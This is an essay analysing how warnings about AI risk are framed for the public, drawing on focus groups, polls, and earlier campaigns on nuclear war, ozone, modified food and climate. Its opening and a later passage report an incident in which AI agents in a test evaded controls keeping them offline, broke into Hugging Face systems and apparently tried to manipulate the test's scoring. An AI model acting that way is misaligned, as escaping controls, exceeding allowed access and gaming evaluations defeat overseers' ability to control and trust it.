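In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got past controls intended to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part and concluded that the agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

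Engagious, a consultancy, tested messages about AI risk on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. It ran dial tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

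For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. People on both sides now found the future dangers plausible, including AI threatening humans by itself. Some in the first round had dismissed these dangers as conjecture. Engagious had expected to earn credibility by starting with everyday harms and then introduce catastrophic ones. It had not foreseen that people would need a real example in between.

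The finding is plausible, but the research was not designed to measure the incident's effect. The focus groups were small and had no control group, and Engagious gives no dial scores or number of participants. It also names no sponsor, so readers can't tell whether whoever paid for the research hoped for this result. Other parts of the script also changed between rounds. The first version said AI was making people dumber, which didn't convince users who felt no dumber themselves. The second said AI was dehumanising, which people liked better, and admitted that AI risk sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the audience more receptive.

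The conservatives' reaction to the executives is also hard to interpret because Engagious presented Musk, Altman and Amodei together. Some conservatives who would have trusted Musk alone, since he had worked for the Trump administration in 2025, may have rejected a message that also relied on the other two. To separate the reactions to each man, researchers would have to attribute the same warning to each one individually.

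When Engagious tested a script that promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy, participants doubted many of those claims too. People may be sceptical of extreme predictions about AI in general, not just frightening ones.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Proposals across the research included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. A campaigner who wants only measures like these may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity. Believability matters more if she wants costly laws or voters who care enough to make politicians act. Some conservative men objected instead that American regulation would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

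### Evidence or frame

If an account of a real break-in convinces people when warnings do not, that might not seem like framing. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson distinguish framing from persuasion, which changes beliefs by providing new information, and most of Engagious's participants learned something new. The incident was also relevant evidence, because several objections in the Rethink Priorities study rest on the claim that AI can only do what people tell it to do, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute that.

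It is much weaker evidence for extinction. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will one day cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. She also thinks an incident like this one is twice as likely in a world heading for that catastrophe as in a world that isn't. By Bayes' rule, she should double the odds:

$$2 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = \frac{0.10}{0.95}$$

This gives a new probability of about 9.5%. If she thought such incidents equally likely in both worlds, she should not change her estimate. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, knew better than most people what had happened to his company, but still put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame points out that the investigation did not measure a rate of future catastrophe, so it can't show whether he is right.

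The framing of the incident affects how likely people think a catastrophe is. One campaigner can stress that agents escaped and deceived people, which suggests that AI may be impossible to control. Another can stress that OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, which suggests that the company was careless and that ordinary regulation is needed. A defender of the industry can say that tests exist to find such problems. These accounts could all be accurate.

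An experiment could separate the effect of the news from the effect of its framing. Researchers would give some people a plain account of the incident and others the same facts with the emphasis on either loss of control or the company's carelessness. A control group would read about something else. Comparing the control group with the people who read the plain account would show the effect of the news, and comparing the groups who read the three accounts would show the effect of emphasis. Researchers would also need to ask whether people already knew about the incident, because those who did may have changed their minds before the experiment began.

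Trippenbach and colleagues found in October 2025 that messages about existential risk were the least popular, but nobody in their survey could have heard of the Hugging Face incident. A message that seemed far-fetched then might seem reasonable now. Relying on incidents is also risky for campaigners, because they can't choose when one will happen, and if an early account proves exaggerated, listeners may doubt the next one.

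Argument may prepare people to take an incident seriously. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Representative Greg Casar was readier to respond to the break-in because Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already convinced him. This is only one anecdote, but the idea could be tested by giving people the argument before the incident, after it or not at all. Mowshowitz also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that concern about AI as a political issue rose sharply in September, after the incident and a researcher's widely shared resignation. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, so many people may now believe in the danger without making it a priority.

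### Science fiction

Campaigners often worry that warnings about AI sound like science fiction. Only 3% of the people who disagreed with the 2023 statement called the risk science fiction, which suggests that few objected mainly for that reason. Others may have thought of science fiction without mentioning it, since "AI will not cause extinction" could be a politer way of saying the same thing.

After hearing about Hugging Face, Engagious's participants brought up films and programmes including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but did not seem to use them to dismiss the danger. Engagious thinks the films gave people a familiar reference point. However, its script had already mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so the references were not entirely spontaneous.

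A film can help people picture a danger that nobody has experienced, but they may picture the wrong one. In *The Terminator*, an AI system starts a nuclear war and sends armed robots after the survivors, and someone who expects that may feel safe as long as she sees no robots. *2001* is closer to what many researchers fear, because the ship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. In *Maximum Overdrive*, another film the participants mentioned, trucks start killing people when the Earth passes through a comet's tail, which seems to teach viewers nothing about AI.

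Yudkowsky objected to such comparisons with films in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), because screenwriters invent events to make a good story, so a film is no evidence that anything like them will happen. By the same reasoning, a warning's resemblance to a film is no evidence against it. When someone brings up *The Terminator*, a campaigner could agree that the film is made up and then describe what happened at Hugging Face. If she brings up the film herself and doesn't follow it with a real case, she may only remind her audience that they have heard this story before as fiction. No published experiment appears to have compared the two approaches.

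## Campaigns about earlier technical risks

Earlier campaigns about nuclear war, damage to the ozone layer, genetically modified food and climate change had to persuade the public of dangers that most people couldn't check for themselves. They ran for years and reached whole countries, which makes them more realistic evidence about framing than any survey experiment. But each happened only once and had no control group, so it is easy to credit a frame with changes that came from prices, politics or luck.

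### The freeze and *The Day After*

In the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple and treated both countries alike. American officials also helped the movement by talking as though a nuclear war would be survivable. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that polls in 1982 showed as many as eight in ten Americans supporting a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one.

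On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about families in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched. The film doesn't show who started the war or how anyone could have prevented it. Its makers turned down the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, and they cut a reference to American missiles in Europe.

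Freeze groups tried to supply the missing remedy. They got advance copies of the film, organised viewing parties and trained members to give interviews. One new group wanted to advertise its telephone number during the broadcast, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or in the next 48 hours. ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz as soon as the film ended, so many viewers heard the government's remedy before the movement's. Shultz said the United States kept nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them, and that the government wanted both sides to have fewer.

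Two studies of the film's effects seem to disagree. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to help prevent a war, were less hopeful of surviving one, and had less desire to survive. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, perhaps because of the publicity.

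Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* aired, some before the film and some after. They found no change in views on weapons or nuclear war. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new anti-nuclear campaign. The only surprising result was that the film helped President Reagan, as foreign crises often help presidents.

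The studies conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly measured salience, feelings and intentions and the other measured opinions about policy. A viewer could think about nuclear war far more than before and still believe that missiles prevent it. The timing differed too. The press had been discussing the film for weeks before the broadcast, so if the publicity had already affected people, the first telephone interviews would have missed the change. Support for a freeze was also already so high that few people were left to persuade.

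Schofield and Pavelchak's design has a different weakness. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks in Geneva. If people interviewed after that were worried, these events could have been a cause as well as the film.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the film raised salience and mobilised the public. The claim about salience is reasonable, but the claim about mobilisation relies on what people said they intended to do, and Crossen and colleagues found little sign that people acted on those intentions.

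Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After* with affecting policy. Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) counts the viewing among the events that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck saw no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan kept insisting on the missiles in Europe and sped up research on defences against Soviet missiles. The Soviet military had also nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a first strike that autumn, so even if Reagan did change course, the film was only one possible reason.

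### Memories of Hiroshima

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the film's impact to memories of bombed cities and to the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that children saw at school. This explanation fits viewers in London or Dresden better than viewers in Kansas, because no enemy had bombed a city on the American mainland and the median American in 1983 was about 31, too young to remember the war. It also doesn't fit the timing well. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer wrote that Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, when memories of the war were fresher than in 1983. The arms build-up and the talk of surviving a nuclear war explain the revival of interest better.

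Hiroshima gave the freeze movement proof that the weapon worked, an advantage AI campaigners lack. Supporters of deterrence accepted that a nuclear bomb could destroy Kansas City and argued about how to prevent it, whereas many people still doubt that AI could escape human control. Such proof persuades people born after the bombing as effectively as it persuades survivors, so it has little to do with the self-reference effect. AI campaigners may therefore be able to use evidence to persuade people who have no memories of an AI disaster.

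### A shield with a hole in it

Nobody had experienced ozone loss when campaigners first warned about it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the upper atmosphere and would destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer. One 1971 estimate was that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

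The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why the public grasped the ozone threat and not climate change. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he assumed that most people know little science, but argued that the ozone threat could still produce some understanding and concern. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* explains his point by noting that people heard the ozone layer was a shield and knew from *Star Trek* what happens to a spaceship when its shields fail.

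It is less clear how much the public understood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that many Americans could not tell ozone loss from climate change. *The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts* (Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog) tested metaphors such as "carbon footprint" on 510 people. Some metaphors made readers feel they understood slightly better but did not improve their actual comprehension. Still, feeling that they understand may be enough to make people change what they buy, such as their deodorant.

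Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans responded to warnings about the ozone layer by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols. British scientists didn't report the severe thinning over Antarctica that became known as the ozone hole until 1985, so the campaign's most famous image can't explain the public's first response. Sunstein credits the vividness of skin cancer, the image of the ozone layer as a "protective shield" and how little people sacrificed by giving up aerosols.

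Ozone loss also put Europeans at risk of skin cancer, but Sunstein describes most European publics as relatively indifferent to it. Their governments listened to chemical companies, and CFC exports were valuable to Britain. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because ozone loss received so much attention in the American media, but it shows that a danger to health and an easy remedy do not guarantee a public response.

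The ozone hole may have mattered more to diplomats. NASA's satellite maps, which newspapers and television showed, used contrasting colours that made thin ozone look like a gap in the sky. The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, officially set the hole aside because nobody had yet explained it. A NASA scientist showed them the pictures anyway, and one delegate later compared the pictures to evidence that a judge tells a jury to ignore.

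Sunstein himself explains the ozone treaty by how far its benefits to the United States exceeded its costs. American officials estimated that unchecked ozone loss would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165, and that preventing them was worth far more than it would cost. The country would have gained even by acting alone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) accepts that cancer seemed more real to people than rising seas but, like Sunstein, gives more weight to the interests of states.

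Companies also changed their position. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told senators that the theory was "purely speculative", but in 1986 the company supported international limits. By then the industry had made progress on substitutes. Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* adds that American firms feared new domestic rules would put them at a disadvantage unless foreign competitors faced rules too.

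In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that far more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss. The second objection supports the view that a vivid image of the danger matters less than a cheap remedy. But the two overlap in the ozone case, because skin cancer made the danger easy to picture and its prevention also accounted for much of the benefit in the government's cost-benefit analysis.

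### Frankenfood

In 1992, Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, wrote to the *New York Times* that if scientists wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", it might be time to light some torches and head to the castle. The word alone suggests a monster, a reckless inventor and an angry crowd.

An American coined the word "Frankenfood", but the campaign against genetically modified food had far more success in Europe. American farmers planted modified soya and maize on a huge scale, while the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The word alone cannot explain this difference, since people on both sides of the Atlantic could use it. It also did not immediately put British shoppers off. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified, and at first it sold well.

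George Gaskell and colleagues compared surveys, press coverage and regulation in Europe and the United States in *Worlds Apart?* (1999). Europeans were more likely to believe alarming claims about genetically modified food, such as that eating it could change a person's genes. Americans trusted their regulators more. Surveys like these can't show whether campaigners created these beliefs or benefited from them.

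Europeans already had a reason to distrust regulators. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Later that year, American soya arrived in Europe with genetically modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid the modified ones. The US government didn't require labels, and many people there ate modified food without knowing.

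American opinion may also have been less favourable than American policy suggests. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64% of respondents opposed such food. Of these opponents, 71% wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. In Europe, similar opposition could affect what was sold because supermarkets could remove modified ingredients at little cost. Shoppers lost nothing from the removal because the early crops mainly helped farmers.

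The campaign also shows that a frame can succeed without being accurate. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no good evidence that the modified foods on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Campaigners had other objections that don't depend on whether the food is safe, such as the power of seed companies, but the word "Frankenfood" suggests that the food itself is dangerous.

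### Climate as disaster, health and economics

Ozone campaigners could suggest roll-on deodorant as a substitute for aerosol sprays, but climate campaigners have no equally simple substitute to offer. They have also struggled to hold people's attention. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that scientists' warnings attracted little public notice until the drought of summer 1988, and that people became less receptive to them as concern about the drought faded.

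Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is the best-known catastrophe message, and there is unusually good evidence of how some of its viewers responded. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), Grant Jacobsen examined sales of carbon offsets, which let people pay to cancel out some of their emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas farther away. At other times, the two kinds of area had similar buying patterns. The film probably caused some people to buy offsets, although cinemas may have chosen to show it where interest was already growing. There was little evidence that these buyers bought offsets again a year later.

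Other campaigners have presented climate change as a threat to health. *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (Myers et al., 2012) compared this frame with environmental and national security frames. The health frame was the most likely to make people hopeful, while the security frame angered some people who already doubted climate change. But *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) found that arguments about health or economic benefits won no more support for climate policy than the usual argument about reducing climate risks.

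An economic frame also suits opponents of climate action. In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Aaron McCright and Dunlap (2000) found that American conservative groups argued that the evidence was weak, that warming might be beneficial and that the proposed policies would do more harm than good. A campaigner who promises green jobs therefore invites an argument about costs with opponents who have prepared for it.

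### Fear with and without a remedy

*Effects of fear and specificity of recommendation upon attitudes and behavior*, a 1965 paper by Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones, describes an experiment on fear and action. The researchers gave Yale students either a frightening or a milder booklet about tetanus and urged them to get a free injection at the university health centre. Some students also received a map and help planning when to go.

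Of the students who received the map and plan, 28% got the injection, compared with 3% of those who did not. Each group had only about 30 students, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The more frightening booklet changed attitudes without producing more injections. Fear still seems to have played some part, because no one got the injection in another group that received the plan without either booklet. The students already knew where the health centre was, so the map probably helped by making them think about when they would go.

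Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is one possible explanation of how people respond to warnings. People who hear about a danger first judge whether it is serious and affects them. If so, they judge whether anything they can do would help. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, perhaps by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) reported a similar reaction among 97 students who read an article on global warming that ended with either possible solutions or disaster. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the version that ended in disaster.

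Researchers disagree about how much harm frightening messages do when they offer no remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues' large review of fear appeals found that messages worked better when they assured people that they could act, but it found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) covered only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Few experiments met these criteria, but those that did were the best suited to the question. The largest climate test gives some support to the view that people must feel able to act, since its gloomiest message made them more willing to share information online, which is easy, but no more willing to do tedious work that would pay for planting trees.

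The aerosol campaign asked people to do something as easy as getting the injection. *The Day After* gave its audience no instructions, and Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to prevent a war after watching it. They also expressed a stronger intention to act, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Witte's model. Perhaps they intended to act because they were upset, but then felt that telephoning the White House was unlikely to help much.

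### Features that differed between the campaigns

Five features that varied across these campaigns might explain their results:

| Feature | Nuclear war | Ozone loss | Modified food | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid image | A mushroom cloud over Kansas City | A shield, later with a hole in it | Frankenstein's monster | Melting ice and floods |
| Named culprit | Two governments, each blaming the other | A few chemical companies | Seed companies, above all Monsanto | Oil companies, but also nearly everyone who uses energy |
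| Available remedy | An agreement with a distrusted rival | Other sprays, later substitute chemicals | Food without modified ingredients | Replacing most of the world's energy supply |
| Personal exposure | Total, but only if war came | Skin cancer | Possible at any meal | Distant for many people until recently |
| Organised opponents | The White House and conservative groups | Chemical companies, some of which changed sides | Seed companies and the US government | Fossil fuel companies and conservative groups |

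Four cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially since the ozone campaign had nearly all of them. A vivid image was clearly not enough, because every campaign had one. Large numbers of shoppers changed what they bought only in the ozone and food campaigns, where there was an alternative on the same shelf. Supporters of a nuclear freeze could not bring one about through their purchases, and even if they voted for it, two governments had to agree to it.

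## Campaigns about AI risk and the attention they drew

Since 2023, campaigners worried about AI have mostly asked companies and governments to act, because consumers can do little to slow AI down. They have disagreed about which danger to stress, whom to blame, and how much to ask for.

### From a pause to a ban

The first campaign to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs, replace humanity or end human control of civilisation, and they blamed laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". The letter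 combined a catastrophe frame with an everyday-harm frame and identified a culprit and a remedy.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It did not blame anyone or propose a law, which probably made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. An executive can agree that extinction matters without agreeing that his own company should stop. But the statement gave members of the public who were persuaded by it no specific action to demand.

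Yudkowsky and Soares named the danger just as bluntly in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Anyone" may be the most useful word in the title because it implicitly counters the race frame. If a superintelligent system would kill everybody no matter who built it, beating China to it would be pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop developing such systems.

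In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It first acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Because it separates useful tools from the systems it would ban, people who like their chatbots can still sign it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, a former adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry. If people take their cues from who supports a position, as Cohen's students did from their political parties, such a mixed list could matter more than the statement's wording.

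Campaigns about harm to children could point to specific victims. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and that same week 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." These campaigns used an everyday-harm frame, with an obvious culprit and courts ready to hear the case. The attorneys general also wished the companies success in the race for AI dominance, accepting the race that the signatories of the pause letter had condemned. A campaign can evidently make people angry about chatbots without making them doubt that AI should advance as fast as possible.

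In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to talk about its speed. Employees wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Pacing development means controlling its speed without stopping it. This is a weaker demand than a "pause" or "ban", so it is easier for an executive to make. The word may also leave the public unsure whether Amodei thinks the AI being developed will be safe.

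### Growth, cures and competition with China

Opponents of regulation can argue that delaying AI would do harm, so they rarely need to claim that AI is harmless. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Like a catastrophe frame, his argument centers on mass death, but he blames it on the people who urge caution.

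People who fear AI have also promised cures. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He sees no contradiction between this hope and his warnings. But a reader who believes the promise and has a sick relative has good reason to resent anyone who wants to slow AI development.

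The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the largest industry-funded campaign group named itself Leading the Future. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, describes "an enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI". In the same sentence he promises responsible policies to protect workers, families and communities. A campaign about AI's everyday harms would also say it was protecting these people, so audiences may find it hard to tell the two sides apart.

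Polls suggest that the appeal to competition is fairly weak. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The wording somewhat favored the first option, since few people oppose being careful. The October 2026 AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) is a better test because people could rate every goal as important. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

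Neither poll measured whether hearing the case for beating China changes people's views. Someone who ranks competition last in a survey could still change their mind after watching an advertisement about Chinese weapons.

### Election advertising that doesn't mention AI

The 2026 midterm elections should have been a good place to see these frames compete, because both sides were well funded. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's network raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

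Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. One promoted a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA". Another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both, through separate committees aimed at Democrats and Republicans. Committees funded by Public First Action took a similar approach. In Texas, they backed a Republican and a Democrat with advertisements that took opposite attitudes to Trump.

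Distrust of AI is common in both parties, which explains why an industry group would avoid mentioning it, but not why a group with a popular position on AI safety would also keep quiet. The likely reason is that both sides were trying to elect friendly candidates rather than change opinions of AI, and other issues move more votes. If so, the sponsors had concluded that AI was a weak election issue, although Koltai does not report what their private tests showed.

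In one race, the spending became news. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, though as the losing candidate he had a reason to believe this. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the groups then changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

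*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that Public First celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" after the vote. The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The Republican candidate in South Carolina lost despite more than $2 million in support, but Republicans did badly across the country, and Leading the Future also backed dozens of winners from both parties, many of them in safe seats. To show that AI money hurt candidates, someone would have to compare them with similar Republicans who received none. Even that comparison would be weak evidence of how voters respond to messages on AI, since so many of the advertisements didn't contain any.

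### Where AI ranks among other issues

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, the book and the superintelligence statement. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern, although only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation's press release about the survey, claimed that concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream.

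A survey from June 2026 seems to support it, but the results aren't directly comparable with Seismic's, which covered different countries and asked different questions. Public First, a British research firm (not the American campaign group), polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third placed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. A person may well think AI will be a serious problem by 2031 and still consider unemployment more important today. Without a repeat of Seismic's question, nobody can say how much of the difference represents a change of opinion.

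American polls from autumn 2026 show the same difficulty. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, while the economy came first with 84%. A month later, an exit poll reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decisions. The exit poll covered only people who had voted, offered different answer options, and combined AI with data centres. In the Pew survey, 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. A voter who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill would count towards the 56% even if she had never thought about AI escaping human control.

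Gallup is the only one of these pollsters to ask the same open-ended question nearly every month. It asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. AI has no category of its own in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% between January and September 2026. In July, fewer than six of the 1,200 people interviewed gave an answer in that category.

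The question is a harsh test of the campaigns. Gallup (2026) reports that in the same July survey only 4% named healthcare and 1% the environment, including climate change, after decades of campaigning on both. Someone afraid of losing her job to AI might also answer "jobs", which belongs in another category. And in a sample of 1,200, chance can move a figure of 1% by more than half a point either way, so the number of people who put AI first could double without Gallup being able to detect it. The series shows that the public has not come to see AI as one of the leading national problems, but it can't show smaller gains.

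### Whether people have become more worried

Concern is easier to track over time than salience because more pollsters have repeated a question on it. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good. The Fox News survey repeated a question on worry from two years earlier, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated one from that March. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports another Gallup series.

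| Answer | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023, 50% in June 2025 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley University) | 40% in 2023 | 31% in 2024 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56% in 2023 | 63% in December 2025 |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad) | 20% of workers in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
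| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Nearly the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

The largest increase is the 14 points in the first row. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between those two surveys, but most Americans also first heard of ChatGPT in that period. The figure then stayed the same over two more years of campaigning. In the second row, concern fell in the year after the extinction statement, perhaps because people had got used to chatbots or because the disasters they had read about had not happened.

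The rise in the Fox News survey is too large to be due to chance. If the earlier survey was about the same size, the 95% interval for the change is roughly 3 to 11 points. But the surveys were two years apart, so the rise might have come before or after the news about teenagers' suicides. The rise was largest among liberals and voters under 30, at 13 points each.

The last row covers the most eventful six months in the table, which included the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay. Neither seems to have changed how people expected AI to affect their own lives. Those expectations may be a poor measure of concern about AI risk, since a person can think that AI agents threaten the country and still find her own chatbot useful. In the September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured making developers meet independent safety standards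 even if that slowed AI down. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), which fits the FrameWorks Institute's account of how readily Americans blame bad actors.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article, worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If many people feel as he does, another warning may raise their concern without giving them a reason to act on it.

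Democrats and Republicans have also begun to differ on AI. In the October 2026 Pew survey, AI was very important to 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% of supporters of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Majorities in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control, so voters seem to disagree more about urgency than about the goal. Trump's opposition to slowing AI development could explain part of the gap, as could Democrats' general unhappiness with whatever happens while he is president.

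Most of these figures come from the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries Pew Research Center surveyed that spring.

### Searches for AI regulation

Internet searches may be a better sign of unprompted interest than survey answers, because nobody asks people to make them. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a phrase. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside news about suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as evidence that such stories move the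 public in a way that warnings about extinction do not.

The chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Google Trends gives the busiest point on the chart a score of 100 and scales everything else to match, so "near zero" in 2023 means only that there were few searches compared with the later peak. Also, people who had just heard about the pause letter may have searched for "AI pause" or "GPT-4" instead.

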